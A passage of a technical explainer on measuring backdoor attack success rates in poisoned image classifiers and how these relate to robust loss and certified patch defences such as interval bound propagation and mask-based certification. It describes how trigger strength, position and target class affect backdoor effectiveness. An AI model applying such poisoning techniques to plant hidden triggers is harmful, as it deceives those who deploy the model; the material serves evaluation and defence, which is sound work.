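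A bootstrap can account for both kinds of variation at once. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), another study of attacks on language models, redraws its attack runs and its 60 test items at random, with replacement, and recalculates the success rates each time. The middle 95% of the results from 10,000 repetitions form the interval. It uses the same redrawn items for both conditions in a comparison, which cancels most of the noise from the items. A backdoor tester could do the same with training runs and test images, although a bootstrap from only three or four runs will probably understate the variation.

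Backdoor researchers report uncertainty in different ways. *Dark Distillation* (2025), on backdoors in small synthetic training sets that stand in for large real ones, gives means and standard deviations over 10 seeds. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), on models that generate both text and images, gives success rates over 1,000 outputs but no error bars across training runs, because repeating every poisoning experiment would require too many resources. It cites instead its large evaluation set and consistent trends across models. The large set makes the rate for each trained model precise, and the trends are some evidence that the attack works generally, but neither measures how much the rate would change if someone trained the same model again.

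The mean and standard deviation poorly describe results as lopsided as Sleeper Agent's. The median and interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results) can describe them better. With only a few runs, the simplest choice is to report every run's success rate.

### Success rates for each class

The overall success rate is an average over source classes. If $n_c$ of the $n$ non-target test inputs belong to class $c$, and the trigger sends a fraction $\hat{p}_c$ of them to the target label, then

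$$\hat{p} = \sum_{c \neq t} \frac{n_c}{n}\,\hat{p}_c.$$

Common classes count for more, so a rare class can fail almost every time and barely change the total. In this invented example, the target label is a speed-limit sign:

| Source class | Test images | Labelled as speed limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road | 3,000 | 15 | 0.005 |
| No entry | 1,000 | 4 | 0.004 |
| Yield | 900 | 5 | 0.006 |
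| Stop | 100 | 97 | 0.970 |
| All non-target signs | 5,000 | 121 | 0.024 |

The trigger makes the model classify nearly every stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but the overall rate of 2.4% would look like a successful defence. Giving each class equal weight raises the average to about 25%, which indicates a problem, but only the individual rates show which classes are affected.

Results for single classes are less precise because they rest on fewer images. The exact 95% interval for the 97 stop signs out of 100 is about 0.91 to 0.99, which is narrow enough for this conclusion. With ten images of a class and no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. When a tester looks for the worst of many classes, chance also tends to inflate the highest estimate. One remedy is to divide the permitted failure probability among the classes. On MNIST with target 0, the smallest of the nine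 remaining classes is the digit 5, with 892 images. Splitting a 1% failure probability equally among the nine gives each a Hoeffding half-width of at most 0.065, and all nine intervals contain their true rates with at least 99% confidence.

The choice of target class also affects the rate. Truong and colleagues trained ten networks for each of five target flowers under each of five training methods. The target made little difference to clean accuracy but a significant difference to the success rate. In a separate experiment, they poisoned the same number of images from either one source class or all the non-target classes. In all six combinations of network and dataset, the average success rate was higher with all the non-target classes (0.35 to 0.97) than with one source class (0.13 to 0.58). They suggest that a model learns the trigger better when it appears on many classes. The averages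 don't show whether the one-class backdoors were weak on every class or worked well on their source class and poorly on the others, but separate success rates for each source class would.

### Strength and position of the test trigger

Chen and colleagues' face-recognition experiment showed that testing with a stronger trigger than the one used for poisoning can greatly raise the success rate. Turner and colleagues found the same effect across all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They trained networks on images with a barely visible pattern of strength 16 in the corners, then tested each network with both that pattern and a full-strength version. Wherever the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one succeeded essentially 100% of the time.

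A backdoor with a modest success rate on the training trigger can therefore work almost perfectly with a stronger one. The faint trigger gives the more realistic estimate if people or filters inspect the inputs at test time; otherwise, the full-strength result is closer to the actual risk. Some published rates already use a stronger trigger. Narcissus, an attack that keeps the correct labels on its poisoned images, and the two "adaptive" attacks that Tajalli and colleagues tested all use larger changes at test time than in training.

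A backdoor can be less effective when the trigger is moved from its position in the training images. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied models that learn to match images with captions. They added a small checkerboard patch to the upper left corner of 75 images in a training set of 3 million. The attack was weaker when they placed the patch randomly in test images than when they kept it in that corner. Placing the patch randomly in the training images had almost no effect with 75 poisoned images, but with more than about 300 it produced a stronger backdoor than fixed placement did. That backdoor also worked equally well wherever the patch appeared in test images. A tester who tries only the original corner could therefore overestimate how well a fixed-position backdoor works elsewhere.

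Carlini and Terzis measured these effects with a score that has lower variance than the success rate. The score measures how much more similar the model's internal representations of two patched images are than those of two ordinary images. They chose it because eight models per setting were enough, while their success-rate experiment had needed 32 models for each of three poisoning levels, about 10,000 GPU hours in total. The score was 2.5 for the 75 images with the patch in its original corner. Higher scores go with more successful attacks, but a score of 2.5 can't be converted directly into a percentage of misclassified images.

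Truong and colleagues measured success rates for a black square in a fixed position and for the same square at random positions. The fixed square had a higher success rate in all six combinations of network and dataset, for example 0.75 against 0.64 for one network on the flower photographs. But the random square moved during both poisoning and testing, so the results don't show what happens when someone moves a trigger that a network learned in one place.

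Besides changing a trigger's position, printing and photographing it adds blur, glare and perspective distortion, and alters its colours. A rate measured by pasting exact pixels into image files doesn't account for these effects. Gu and colleagues' Post-it note on a real stop sign showed that a physical trigger can work, but one success in one trial rules out only true rates below 5%, at the one-sided 95% confidence level. Estimating the rate for stickers requires photographs of many different signs, at varied distances and in varied light, because twenty photographs of the same sign are closer to one trial than to twenty.

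### What to report

A published success rate should come with enough detail for another tester to repeat the measurement and judge its precision:

- the target label, and which test inputs count
- the number of successes and the number of inputs, overall and for each source class
- the confidence interval, its level and the method used to calculate it
- the position, size and strength of the trigger, both in the poisoned data and at test time
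- the number of training runs, what changed between them and the rate for each run
- the rate for an unpoisoned model on the same triggered inputs

The entry for a single network can be short. An invented one for MNIST might read: "The target label is 0. The trigger is a faint 'X' of strength 0.3 in the top-left corner, identical in training and testing. The network labelled 451 of 9,020 non-target test images as 0 (exact 99% interval 0.044 to 0.056). Source class 7 had the highest rate, with 212 of 1,028; the full class table is attached. An unpoisoned network labelled 3 of 9,020 as 0. The results are from one training run."

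## Robust loss under a patch adversary and its relation to the success rate

The backdoor success rate measures the effect of one fixed trigger, whereas robust loss allows a patch adversary to choose a different patch for each input. If the trigger is one of the patches the adversary may use, the two measures constrain each other, but neither determines the other. A classifier can have a success rate of 1 and a robust loss of 0.02, or a success rate of 0 and a robust loss of 1.

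### The definition

For a classifier $h$ and a patch class $\mathcal{F}$, robust loss is

$$\text{RL} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\sup_{\text{patch}\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbb{1}\{h(\text{patch}(x)) \neq y\}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The supremum, written sup, is here simply the largest value that the indicator takes over the whole patch class. The formula is easiest to read from the inside outwards:

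1. Take one input $x$ with true label $y$ and apply one patch. The indicator is 1 if the classifier then gives any label other than $y$.
2. Try every patch in $\mathcal{F}$ on the same input. The supremum is 1 if at least one patch causes an error and 0 if none does.
3. Average over inputs. An average of zeros and ones is the share of ones, so robust loss is the probability that at least one patch fools the classifier on a random input.

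The supremum is inside the expectation, so the adversary sees the input before choosing the patch. With the supremum outside, the formula would give the error rate of the best single patch, which can be much lower.

The patch class includes the patch that changes nothing, so robust loss is never below clean error. Adding patches to the class can raise robust loss but cannot lower it.

As with the success rate, patches must leave the true label unchanged, or correct answers would count as errors.

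Much of the theory of adversarial examples uses different notation for the same idea. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) describes an adversary who can replace a test point $x$ with any point in a set $\mathcal{U}(x)$ of permitted alterations. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) takes the supremum over that set instead of over patches. A patch class produces such a set for every input:

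$$\mathcal{U}(x) = \{\text{patch}(x) : \text{patch}\in\mathcal{F}\}.$$

Robust loss depends only on the set of altered versions that a patch class can produce from each input. Two patch classes that produce the same sets have the same robust loss, even if they contain different functions.

Papers also differ in the names they use. Manoj and Blum use both "adversarial loss" and "robust loss" for the quantity above. Mądry and colleagues use "adversarial loss" for the result of a similar maximisation over the training loss, which can take values other than 0 and 1, so its average isn't a share of inputs. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on removing backdoors from trained models, uses "adversarial risk" for the share of non-target inputs that the model misclassifies under at least one permitted change. It uses "robust accuracy" for the share of triggered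 non-target inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Because this accuracy is measured with a single trigger, subtracting it from 1 does not give robust loss.

In their MNIST experiments, Manoj and Blum define the patch class by limiting each pixel's change to 0.3 and requiring the change to be the "X" pattern. Read literally, this definition allows the adversary almost nothing but the trigger. But their PGD search allows any change of up to 0.3 per pixel, so the robust losses they report are for that larger class. They also compute robust loss on the poisoned training set, where $y$ is the label in the data and is wrong for every poisoned example. The inequalities below instead concern test data with correct labels.

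### Why the success rate cannot exceed non-target robust loss

The backdoor success rate leaves out inputs from the target class, so the natural comparison is with a robust loss that leaves them out too. Non-target robust loss is

$$\text{RL}_{\neq t} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{\text{patch}\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbb{1}\{h(\text{patch}(x)) \neq y\} \;\middle|\; y \neq t\right].$$

Let $\text{patch}^*$ be the attacker's trigger and suppose that it belongs to $\mathcal{F}$. For any single non-target input,

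$$\mathbb{1}\{h(\text{patch}^*(x)) = t\} \;\leq\; \mathbb{1}\{h(\text{patch}^*(x)) \neq y\} \;\leq\; \sup_{\text{patch}\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbb{1}\{h(\text{patch}(x)) \neq y\}.$$

The left inequality holds because $y$ is not $t$, so a classifier that answers $t$ has made an error. The right one holds because the trigger is among the patches that the supremum covers. Averaging over non-target inputs preserves both inequalities and gives

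$$\text{BSR} \leq \text{RL}_{\neq t}.$$

The same argument works for counts on a test set. If the trigger sends an image to the target label, then some patch can fool that image, so the number of images that some patch can fool is at least the number of successes.

This argument comes from Manoj and Blum's Theorem 30, the appendix version of their result that adversarial training can, under certain assumptions, expose a heavily poisoned training set. In the proof, they write only that a success rate of at least $1-\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ "immediately implies" a non-target robust loss of at least $1-\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$.

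Wei and colleagues state the inequality as a separate proposition with a slightly weaker condition. They require only that $\text{patch}^*(x)$ lie in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ for every non-target input $x$. The adversary must be able to produce each triggered input with some patch, but the trigger function itself need not belong to $\mathcal{F}$.

The inequality gives only an upper bound on the success rate. Manoj and Blum's ordinary network, trained without poisoning, has a robust loss of 1.00 and a success rate of 0.00, which is consistent with that bound. For practically every image, some small change fools the network, but adding the faint "X" does not.

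### Overall robust loss can be lower than the success rate

Let $\pi$ again be the share of inputs that belong to the target class, and let $\text{RL}_{=t}$ be the robust loss on those inputs. Overall robust loss is the weighted average

$$\text{RL} = (1-\pi)\,\text{RL}_{\neq t} + \pi\,\text{RL}_{=t}.$$

The last term cannot be negative. Dropping it and applying the inequality for non-target inputs gives

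$$\text{RL} \;\geq\; (1-\pi)\,\text{RL}_{\neq t} \;\geq\; (1-\pi)\,\text{BSR},$$

where $1-\pi$ is $\Pr[y \neq t]$. Dividing by it turns robust loss into a ceiling on the success rate:

$$\text{BSR} \leq \frac{\text{RL}}{\Pr[y \neq t]}.$$

The claim is false without the division. Suppose the trigger works on every non-target input and no patch can fool the classifier on a target-class input. Then the success rate is 1, but the robust loss is $1-\pi$, which is 0.5 with two balanced classes and 0.02 if 98% of inputs are in the target class.

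| Share of inputs in the target class | Robust loss when the trigger always works and target-class inputs are safe | Highest success rate that a robust loss of 0.02 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.022 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.200 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 1.000 |

The last row could describe a spam filter. If 98% of emails are legitimate and the attacker's target label is "not spam", a filter with a robust loss of 0.02 may still let through every spam email that carries the watermark. The backdoor adds no errors on legitimate emails, because the trigger pushes inputs towards $t$, which is already the correct label for those emails.

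Manoj and Blum remark in the caption of their results table that the success rate "may be less than the value of the robust loss". That is correct, but it may also be greater. The excess has a limit, because the lower bound on robust loss rearranges to

$$\text{BSR} - \text{RL} \;\leq\; \pi\,\text{BSR} \;\leq\; \pi.$$

On the MNIST test set, with 0 as the target, $\pi$ is 0.098, so the success rate can exceed robust loss by at most 0.098. The success rate can greatly exceed robust loss only when the target class makes up a large share of the test set.

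Their theory assumes two classes and lets the share of either be anything from 1/50 to 49/50, so the 98% case is the most lopsided one it covers. The proof of Theorem 30 infers a low non-target robust loss from a low overall robust loss because each class has a constant share of the data. Written out, this step divides by $1-\pi$, which can multiply the loss by as much as 50. This is harmless in the proof, because the learner can collect enough data to make the loss as small as necessary. But for a finished classifier with $\pi = 0.98$, a robust loss of 0.01 is still compatible with a success rate of 0.5.

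A tester who has computed robust loss for each input can avoid the problem by reporting it only for non-target inputs. The ceiling also depends on using the true robust loss. A search such as PGD may miss patches that would fool the classifier, in which case its estimate is too low.

### The gap in four steps

Going from the backdoor success rate to robust loss takes four changes in what the tester counts:

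1. any wrong label counts, not just the target label;
2. the best single patch replaces the attacker's trigger;
3. the adversary chooses a patch for each input instead of using one for all;
4. the average covers all inputs, including those in the target class.

The first three changes form a chain in which no number can be smaller than the one before it:

$$\Pr[h(\text{patch}^*(x)) = t \mid y\neq t] \;\leq\; \Pr[h(\text{patch}^*(x)) \neq y \mid y\neq t]$$

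$$\leq\; \sup_{\text{patch}\in\mathcal{F}} \Pr[h(\text{patch}(x)) \neq y \mid y\neq t] \;\leq\; \text{RL}_{\neq t}.$$

Including the target class can move the number either way.

An invented test set has 80 non-target inputs and 20 target-class inputs. The trigger sends 48 of the 80 to the target label and 4 to other wrong labels. The best single patch causes errors on 56 of the 80, while 72 of the 80 are vulnerable to at least one patch, as are 2 of the 20 target-class inputs.

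| What the tester counts | Errors or successes | Inputs | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target label, attacker's trigger (the backdoor success rate) | 48 | 80 | 0.60 | |
| Any wrong label, attacker's trigger | 52 | 80 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Any wrong label, best single patch | 56 | 80 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| Any wrong label, patch chosen for each input (non-target robust loss) | 72 | 80 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
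| The same, with the target class included (robust loss) | 74 | 100 | 0.74 | −0.16 |

Robust loss is 0.14 above the success rate, the net result of a rise of 0.30 and a fall of 0.16. The lower bound on robust loss is $0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.48$, well below the actual value of 0.74. The upper bound on the success rate is $0.74/0.8 = 0.925$, well above the actual value of 0.60.

The order reverses if the trigger has the same effect as before but no patch fools the classifier on any input beyond the 52 already misclassified with the trigger. Non-target robust loss is then $52/80 = 0.65$, and overall robust loss is $52/100 = 0.52$, which is below the success rate of 0.60.

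The chain also limits the gap between the success rate and non-target robust loss. Non-target robust loss is at most 1, so the three increases add up to at most $1-\text{BSR}$. They are all zero if the backdoor always works, but the bound allows almost any amount of other vulnerability if it rarely does.

### Wrong labels other than the target

The first increase is the share of triggered non-target inputs that the classifier assigns to neither the target class nor the correct class. This share is always zero when there are only two classes, as in Manoj and Blum's theory.

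With more classes it can be large, as results from Wei and colleagues show. They report both the success rate and the share of triggered images that the model still classifies correctly, excluding the target class from both. Subtracting the two from 100% gives the share that received some other wrong label. The table covers BadNets, Input-Aware (whose trigger depends on the image) and WaNet (which warps the image slightly), each with 10% of the training data poisoned. Fine-pruning is a defence that removes neurons suspected of supporting the backdoor and then trains the model a little further.

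| Attack and dataset | Defence | Target label | Correct label | Other wrong label | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | None | 95.03% | 4.67% | 0.30% | 91.32% |
| Input-Aware, CIFAR-10 | None | 98.26% | 1.66% | 0.08% | 90.67% |
| Input-Aware, CIFAR-10 | Fine-pruning | 0.04% | 44.54% | 55.42% | 91.74% |
| WaNet, Tiny ImageNet | None | 99.49% | 0.36% | 0.15% | 56.78% |
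| WaNet, Tiny ImageNet | Fine-pruning | 3.94% | 2.38% | 93.68% | 53.84% |

While these backdoors work, almost every error they cause is the one the attacker wanted. After fine-pruning, the Input-Aware trigger almost never produces the target label, but the model still misclassifies more than half of the triggered images, even though it classifies about 92% of clean images correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the model's error is already about 46% without a trigger, and the WaNet trigger raises it to about 98%.

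A success rate near zero doesn't mean the trigger has become harmless. Wei and colleagues score each defence with a rating that depends only on clean accuracy and the success rate. Against the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning gets the best rating of the seven defences they compare, but the model it produces classifies a far smaller share of triggered images correctly than the models from most of the other defences.

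### Better patches and patches chosen for each input

The trigger may not be the single patch that causes the trained classifier to make the most errors. Replacing the trigger with that patch cannot lower the error rate, because the trigger is one of the candidates. In the worked example, 4 more inputs are misclassified after the replacement. The patch that causes the most errors need not send inputs to the target label, or even send them all to the same wrong label.

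Choosing a patch for each input cannot lower the error rate either, because the adversary can still use the best single patch on every input and try another where it fails. In the example, another patch works on 16 of the inputs where the best single patch fails. The increase can be much bigger. If there are ten images and ten patches, and each patch fools the classifier on just one image, a different one for each patch, the error rate is 0.1 under the best single patch and 1 under the patch adversary.

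For a class of $k$ patches, that example is as extreme as possible. The patch adversary's errors are the union of the errors that the individual patches cause, so

$$\text{RL}_{\neq t} \;\leq\; k \times \sup_{\text{patch}\in\mathcal{F}} \Pr[h(\text{patch}(x)) \neq y \mid y \neq t].$$

This limit is useful when there are only a handful of candidate stickers, but $k$ becomes so large that the limit is useless if the candidates include every possible change of up to 0.3 per pixel.

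A single patch function may alter different inputs in different ways, depending on the class $\mathcal{F}$ it comes from. Manoj and Blum use both kinds of class. In one of their examples, each patch adds a single vector $\eta$ to every input. In another, $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function that moves inputs by no more than a fixed distance. That class includes a function that makes the worst permitted change to each input, so its best single patch does as much damage as the patch adversary, and the third increase disappears. The distinction between one patch and many is informative only when each patch is something fixed, such as one pattern of pixel changes.

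A universal adversarial perturbation is a fixed pattern that causes a classifier to misclassify many inputs. According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), some backdoors act like one, but by no means all. Wei and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier defence that searches for a universal perturbation and trains the model to ignore it. The defence assumes that the same pattern activates the backdoor on every image, so it has no guarantee against triggers that vary from image to image. Likewise, in the chain of inequalities, the error rate of the best fixed pattern is a ceiling on the success rate only of fixed-pattern triggers in the class. For a trigger that varies, the tester needs the higher error rate obtained by choosing a patch for each input.

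### Adding the target class

Moving from non-target inputs to all inputs changes the number by

$$\text{RL} - \text{RL}_{\neq t} = \pi\,(\text{RL}_{=t} - \text{RL}_{\neq t}).$$

In the worked example, the change is $0.2 \times (0.10 - 0.90) = -0.16$. It is positive only if target-class inputs are easier to fool than the rest. This can happen because the adversary may use patches unrelated to the backdoor.

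When a test includes inputs from the target class, correct answers on those inputs count as successes and inflate a weak backdoor's success rate. The same answers usually lower robust loss. A paper that includes the target class in both measures can therefore make the gap between them look smaller.

### A tighter upper bound

Non-target robust loss is often far above the success rate. Wei and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor by adversarial training on clean data, hoping that reducing adversarial risk would also reduce the success rate. They found a large gap between the two, an unstable success rate during training and a considerable loss of accuracy. Much of the training went into fixing errors unrelated to the backdoor.

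They narrow the gap by comparing the model under repair with a copy of the original poisoned model. The new bound counts non-target inputs in two ways:

- If the trigger fools the original model on an input, the input counts only when some permitted change makes both models give the same wrong label.
- If the trigger doesn't fool the original model on an input, the input counts when any permitted change fools the repaired model.

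The resulting share still can't be lower than the success rate. Suppose the trigger fools the repaired model on some input. If it also fools the original model, both models output $t$, so they share a wrong label and the input counts. If it doesn't fool the original model, the input counts because the trigger is a permitted change that fools the repaired one. The share also can't exceed the non-target robust loss, because it counts only inputs on which some permitted change fools the repaired model.

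Computing this bound exactly requires the trigger and the target label, and a defender usually has neither. Wei and colleagues therefore apply the shared-label test to every clean input, including those in the target class. They argue that this makes little difference because the original backdoor usually works on nearly every input. But the simplified quantity is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, because it can miss inputs on which the trigger fools only the repaired model. Averaging over the target class also dilutes it, as it does robust loss.

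### When the trigger lies outside the patch class

Every inequality between the success rate and robust loss depends on the adversary being able to produce the triggered inputs. Otherwise, the supremum does not include those inputs, and the robust loss can be 0 while the success rate is 1.

The three-feature classifier described earlier, which returns the sign of $x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3$, shows how. Its trigger raises $x_3$ from 0 to 1. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ always differ by more than 0.2, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains only patches that change $x_3$ by at most 0.1. These patches change the score by at most 0.2, too little to flip its sign, so robust loss is 0. But the trigger raises the score by 2, so the classifier returns plus on every triggered input.

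Whether a trigger is in the class depends on how the class measures size. Manoj and Blum's class limits the change to each pixel to 0.3. Their faint "X" meets that limit, but the same "X" at full strength doesn't, so their robust losses don't bound its success rate. They also cite earlier work that used a single altered pixel as a trigger. Turning a black pixel white affects only one pixel but changes it by 1, so that trigger is outside their class too.

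Some triggers don't fit any class of small changes. A certificate proves that no small change to an input can alter the prediction, but *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* points out that this doesn't protect against physical or semantic triggers. A semantic trigger is a feature that can occur naturally in the input, so the attacker may not need to alter any pixels.

The defence by Wei and colleagues searches for changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. The largest pixel change from WaNet's warping averages 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. The defence worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet, and Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the trigger. This fits the theory, but the defence is a training method and could also have failed for other reasons.

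An average of 0.172 doesn't mean that every triggered image is within the limit. If a share $q$ of non-target inputs have triggered versions that the adversary could produce, a weaker ceiling still holds:

$$\text{BSR} \leq \text{RL}_{\neq t} + (1 - q).$$

On triggered inputs within the patch adversary's reach, the trigger's successes can't outnumber the errors the adversary can cause. In the worst case, the trigger succeeds on all the other inputs. If the non-target robust loss is 0.05 and 90% of triggered inputs are within reach, the success rate is at most 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

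The size of the class also affects what adversarial training achieves. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes tests with different limits on the change per pixel. The success rate rose with the limit up to 12/255 and fell to nearly 0% only at 16/255, where clean accuracy was only about 70%. Training with the smaller limits may have failed to protect the model because the triggers exceeded those limits, but that would not explain why the success rate rose.

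A tester can enlarge $\mathcal{F}$ until it covers the triggers of concern, but this can raise the robust loss, which loosens the ceiling on the success rate. Larger changes are also more likely to alter an image's true label. If each pixel is on a scale from 0 to 1 and can change by up to 1, the adversary can turn any image into any other. Every classifier that uses at least two labels then has a robust loss of 1, and the ceiling doesn't rule out any success rate.

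## Computing robust loss: attacks and certificates

Measuring the backdoor success rate takes one prediction per input, because the tester already has the trigger. That is 9,020 predictions for the MNIST test images that don't show the target digit 0. Robust loss is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under at least one patch in the patch class, so measuring it requires a search on every input. If the adversary may fill any 5-by-5 square of a 28-by-28 greyscale image with any pixel values, the square has 576 possible positions and about $10^{60}$ possible contents at each, which is too many to try them all.

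Testers instead approach the true value from two sides. An attack searches for a patch that works, and each one it finds proves that the input is vulnerable. A certificate is a proof that no patch in the class can change the prediction. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under attack, and $c$ the share that it gets right with a certificate. Then

$$a \;\leq\; \text{RL} \;\leq\; 1 - c.$$

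The remaining inputs are undecided because the attack found no patch that works and the proof also failed. Papers usually report accuracy under attack, $1-a$, and "certified accuracy", $c$. Subtracting each from 1 gives the bounds on robust loss.

### What an attack can miss

Manoj and Blum's PGD search tries only about 400 altered versions of each image, so its result is a lower bound on robust loss.

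An attack's lower bound on robust loss can be far too low. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) retested a defence that dims the parts of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to do inside an adversarial patch. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and put a 42-by-42 pixel patch in a corner of each image. An attack that ignored the dimming step left accuracy at 78%, which suggests a robust loss of 0.22. When they included the dimming step in the attack's calculations, with the same classifier and patch size, accuracy fell to 14%, so robust loss was at least 0.86.

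Some estimates of robust loss must be wrong because they are lower than clean error, which robust loss can never be. Chiang and colleagues also tested a defence that finds the area with the most influence on the loss and blanks it out. On CIFAR-10, the defended classifier got 45.3% of clean images right and 59.3% of attacked ones, which would put clean error at 0.547 and robust loss at only 0.407. The defence blanks out part of every image, which helps when there is a patch but destroys useful detail when there isn't. An attack that took the defence into account cut accuracy to 15.6%.

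A tester can avoid this mistake by counting an input as a failure if the classifier mislabels any tested version of it, including the unaltered image. In a backdoor test, those versions should also include the image with the trigger. The lower bound on non-target robust loss then can't fall below the backdoor success rate.

### How a certificate bounds the loss from above

Chiang and colleagues' own defence was the first with a guarantee against patches of this kind. It uses interval bound propagation, which works as follows:

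1. Fix one position for the patch. Let every pixel inside it take any value from 0 to 1, and keep every other pixel as it is.
2. Calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain the value of each unit in the network.
3. Check whether the correct label's score stays above every other label's score throughout those ranges. If it does, no patch content at that position can change the prediction.
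4. Repeat for every position. The image gets a certificate only if all of them pass.

The ranges are wider than necessary because the method allows units to take extreme values together even when no patch could produce that combination. The proof can therefore fail on an image where no patch can fool the model, so $1-c$ is an upper bound on the loss and not its exact value.

These are their results for networks trained to make the ranges narrow, averaged over three networks:

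| Dataset | Patch size | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 × 2 | 93.9% | 91.6% | 0.061 to 0.084 |
| MNIST | 5 × 5 | 66.1% | 62.0% | 0.339 to 0.380 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 | 45.2% | 41.6% | 0.548 to 0.584 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 | 29.1% | 24.9% | 0.709 to 0.751 |

The brackets are narrow, but the attack figures come from only 400 images, so sampling error could move the 0.339 by nearly 0.05 either way. Most of the loss in the last row is ordinary error, because the network classified 33.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 66.5% for an undefended network.

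Only the upper bound on robust loss puts a limit on how well a backdoor could work. For the MNIST networks with 5-by-5 patches, robust loss is at most 0.380. If the target label is 0, which makes up 9.8% of the test set, any trigger that fits in a 5-by-5 patch has a success rate of at most $0.380/0.902 \approx 0.42$.

Like robust loss, $c$ is better computed on non-target inputs alone. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always outputs the same label gets a certificate for every input of that class. If that label is the target, the backdoor success rate is 1, however high the certified accuracy over all inputs.

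### Small changes everywhere or any change in one place

Research on robust loss mostly uses two patch classes, and it is easy to mistake a result for one as a result for the other. The first allows a small change to every pixel:

$$\mathcal{U}_\infty(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\}.$$

The second allows any change at all inside one small region:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{region}}(x) = \{x' : x' = x \text{ outside some } p \times p \text{ square}\}.$$

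Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the second kind of attack in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), using stickers that an attacker can print and put next to an object. In Manoj and Blum's terms, both kinds of attack are classes of patch functions, although only the second looks like a patch.

A classifier can be completely safe against one class of attack and defenceless against another. For example, suppose 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of one product are mid-grey, with an average brightness of 0.4 and a black corner pixel, while those of a second product average 0.6 and have a white corner pixel. One classifier checks whether the average brightness is above 0.5, and the other checks whether the corner pixel is above 0.5. Changing every pixel by up to 0.3 can fool the first classifier by moving the average past 0.5, but it can't fool the second because it can't move the corner pixel from 0 to 0.5.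 A 5-by-5 patch can fool the second classifier by repainting the corner, but it can't fool the first because it covers only 25 of 784 pixels and shifts the average by at most 0.032.

| Classifier | Robust loss, every pixel changes by at most 0.3 | Robust loss, any 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 1 | 0 |
| Corner pixel | 0 | 1 |

Real networks are less extreme. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a network hardened against patch-shaped triggers, which still succeeded 26.93% of the time. "Composite" triggers, which can spread across much of the image, succeeded every time.

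A certificate's coverage depends on the shape of the altered region as well as the number of pixels in it. A certificate for a square also covers any smaller shape that fits inside the square, but a long line doesn't fit. Chiang and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST against 25-pixel squares. They certified 59.7% of images against those squares but only 32.4% against 25-pixel lines.

Before comparing robust loss with a success rate, a tester should therefore check that the trigger belongs to the class searched. For some triggers from earlier experiments, the answers are:

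| Trigger | Every pixel changes by at most 0.3 | Any 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|
| White 3 × 3 square in a dark corner | No | Yes |
| One pixel turned from black to white | No | Yes |
| Noise blended over the whole image at 20% | Yes | No |
| Faint "X" of strength 0.3 | Yes | Only if the "X" fits in the square |

Blending at 20% replaces a fifth of each pixel's value with the pattern's, so no pixel changes by more than 0.2.

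### Certifying a classifier by masking

Interval bounds take a lot of computation and are hard to use with large networks. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a method that works with any image classifier. The method hides parts of the image and checks whether the prediction changes.

The defender first needs a set of masks in which at least one completely covers the patch, wherever the attacker puts it. For a patch $p$ pixels wide and masks that start every $s$ pixels, a mask width of $p+s-1$ is enough. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) defends 32-by-32 images against 5-by-5 patches. With masks starting every 5 pixels, each has to be 9 pixels wide, and a 6-by-6 grid of them covers the image.

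To classify an image, the defence does the following:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks separately and classify the 36 results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second one, and classify again. If all of those predictions match the first mask's label, return it.
3. If no mask passes that test, return the majority label.

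Suppose a sticker on a stop sign makes 34 of the masked images come out as "speed limit", one as "yield" and one as "stop", where the "stop" mask is the one that hides the sticker. When the defence adds this mask to the "yield" mask, the prediction changes to "stop", so it discards "yield". When it starts from the "stop" mask, adding any second mask still gives "stop", so it returns "stop".

The certificate comes from the clean image. The tester applies every pair of masks to it, counting a single mask as a pair with itself, which makes 666 combinations for 36 masks. If the classifier gets all 666 right, the defence will return the correct label $y$ however the attacker fills and places the patch. The proof follows the three ways the defence can return a label:

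- The 36 labels can't all agree on a wrong answer. One mask hides the patch completely, and the result is identical to a masked clean image, which the classifier gets right.
- A mask with a wrong label can't pass the second test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back $y$.
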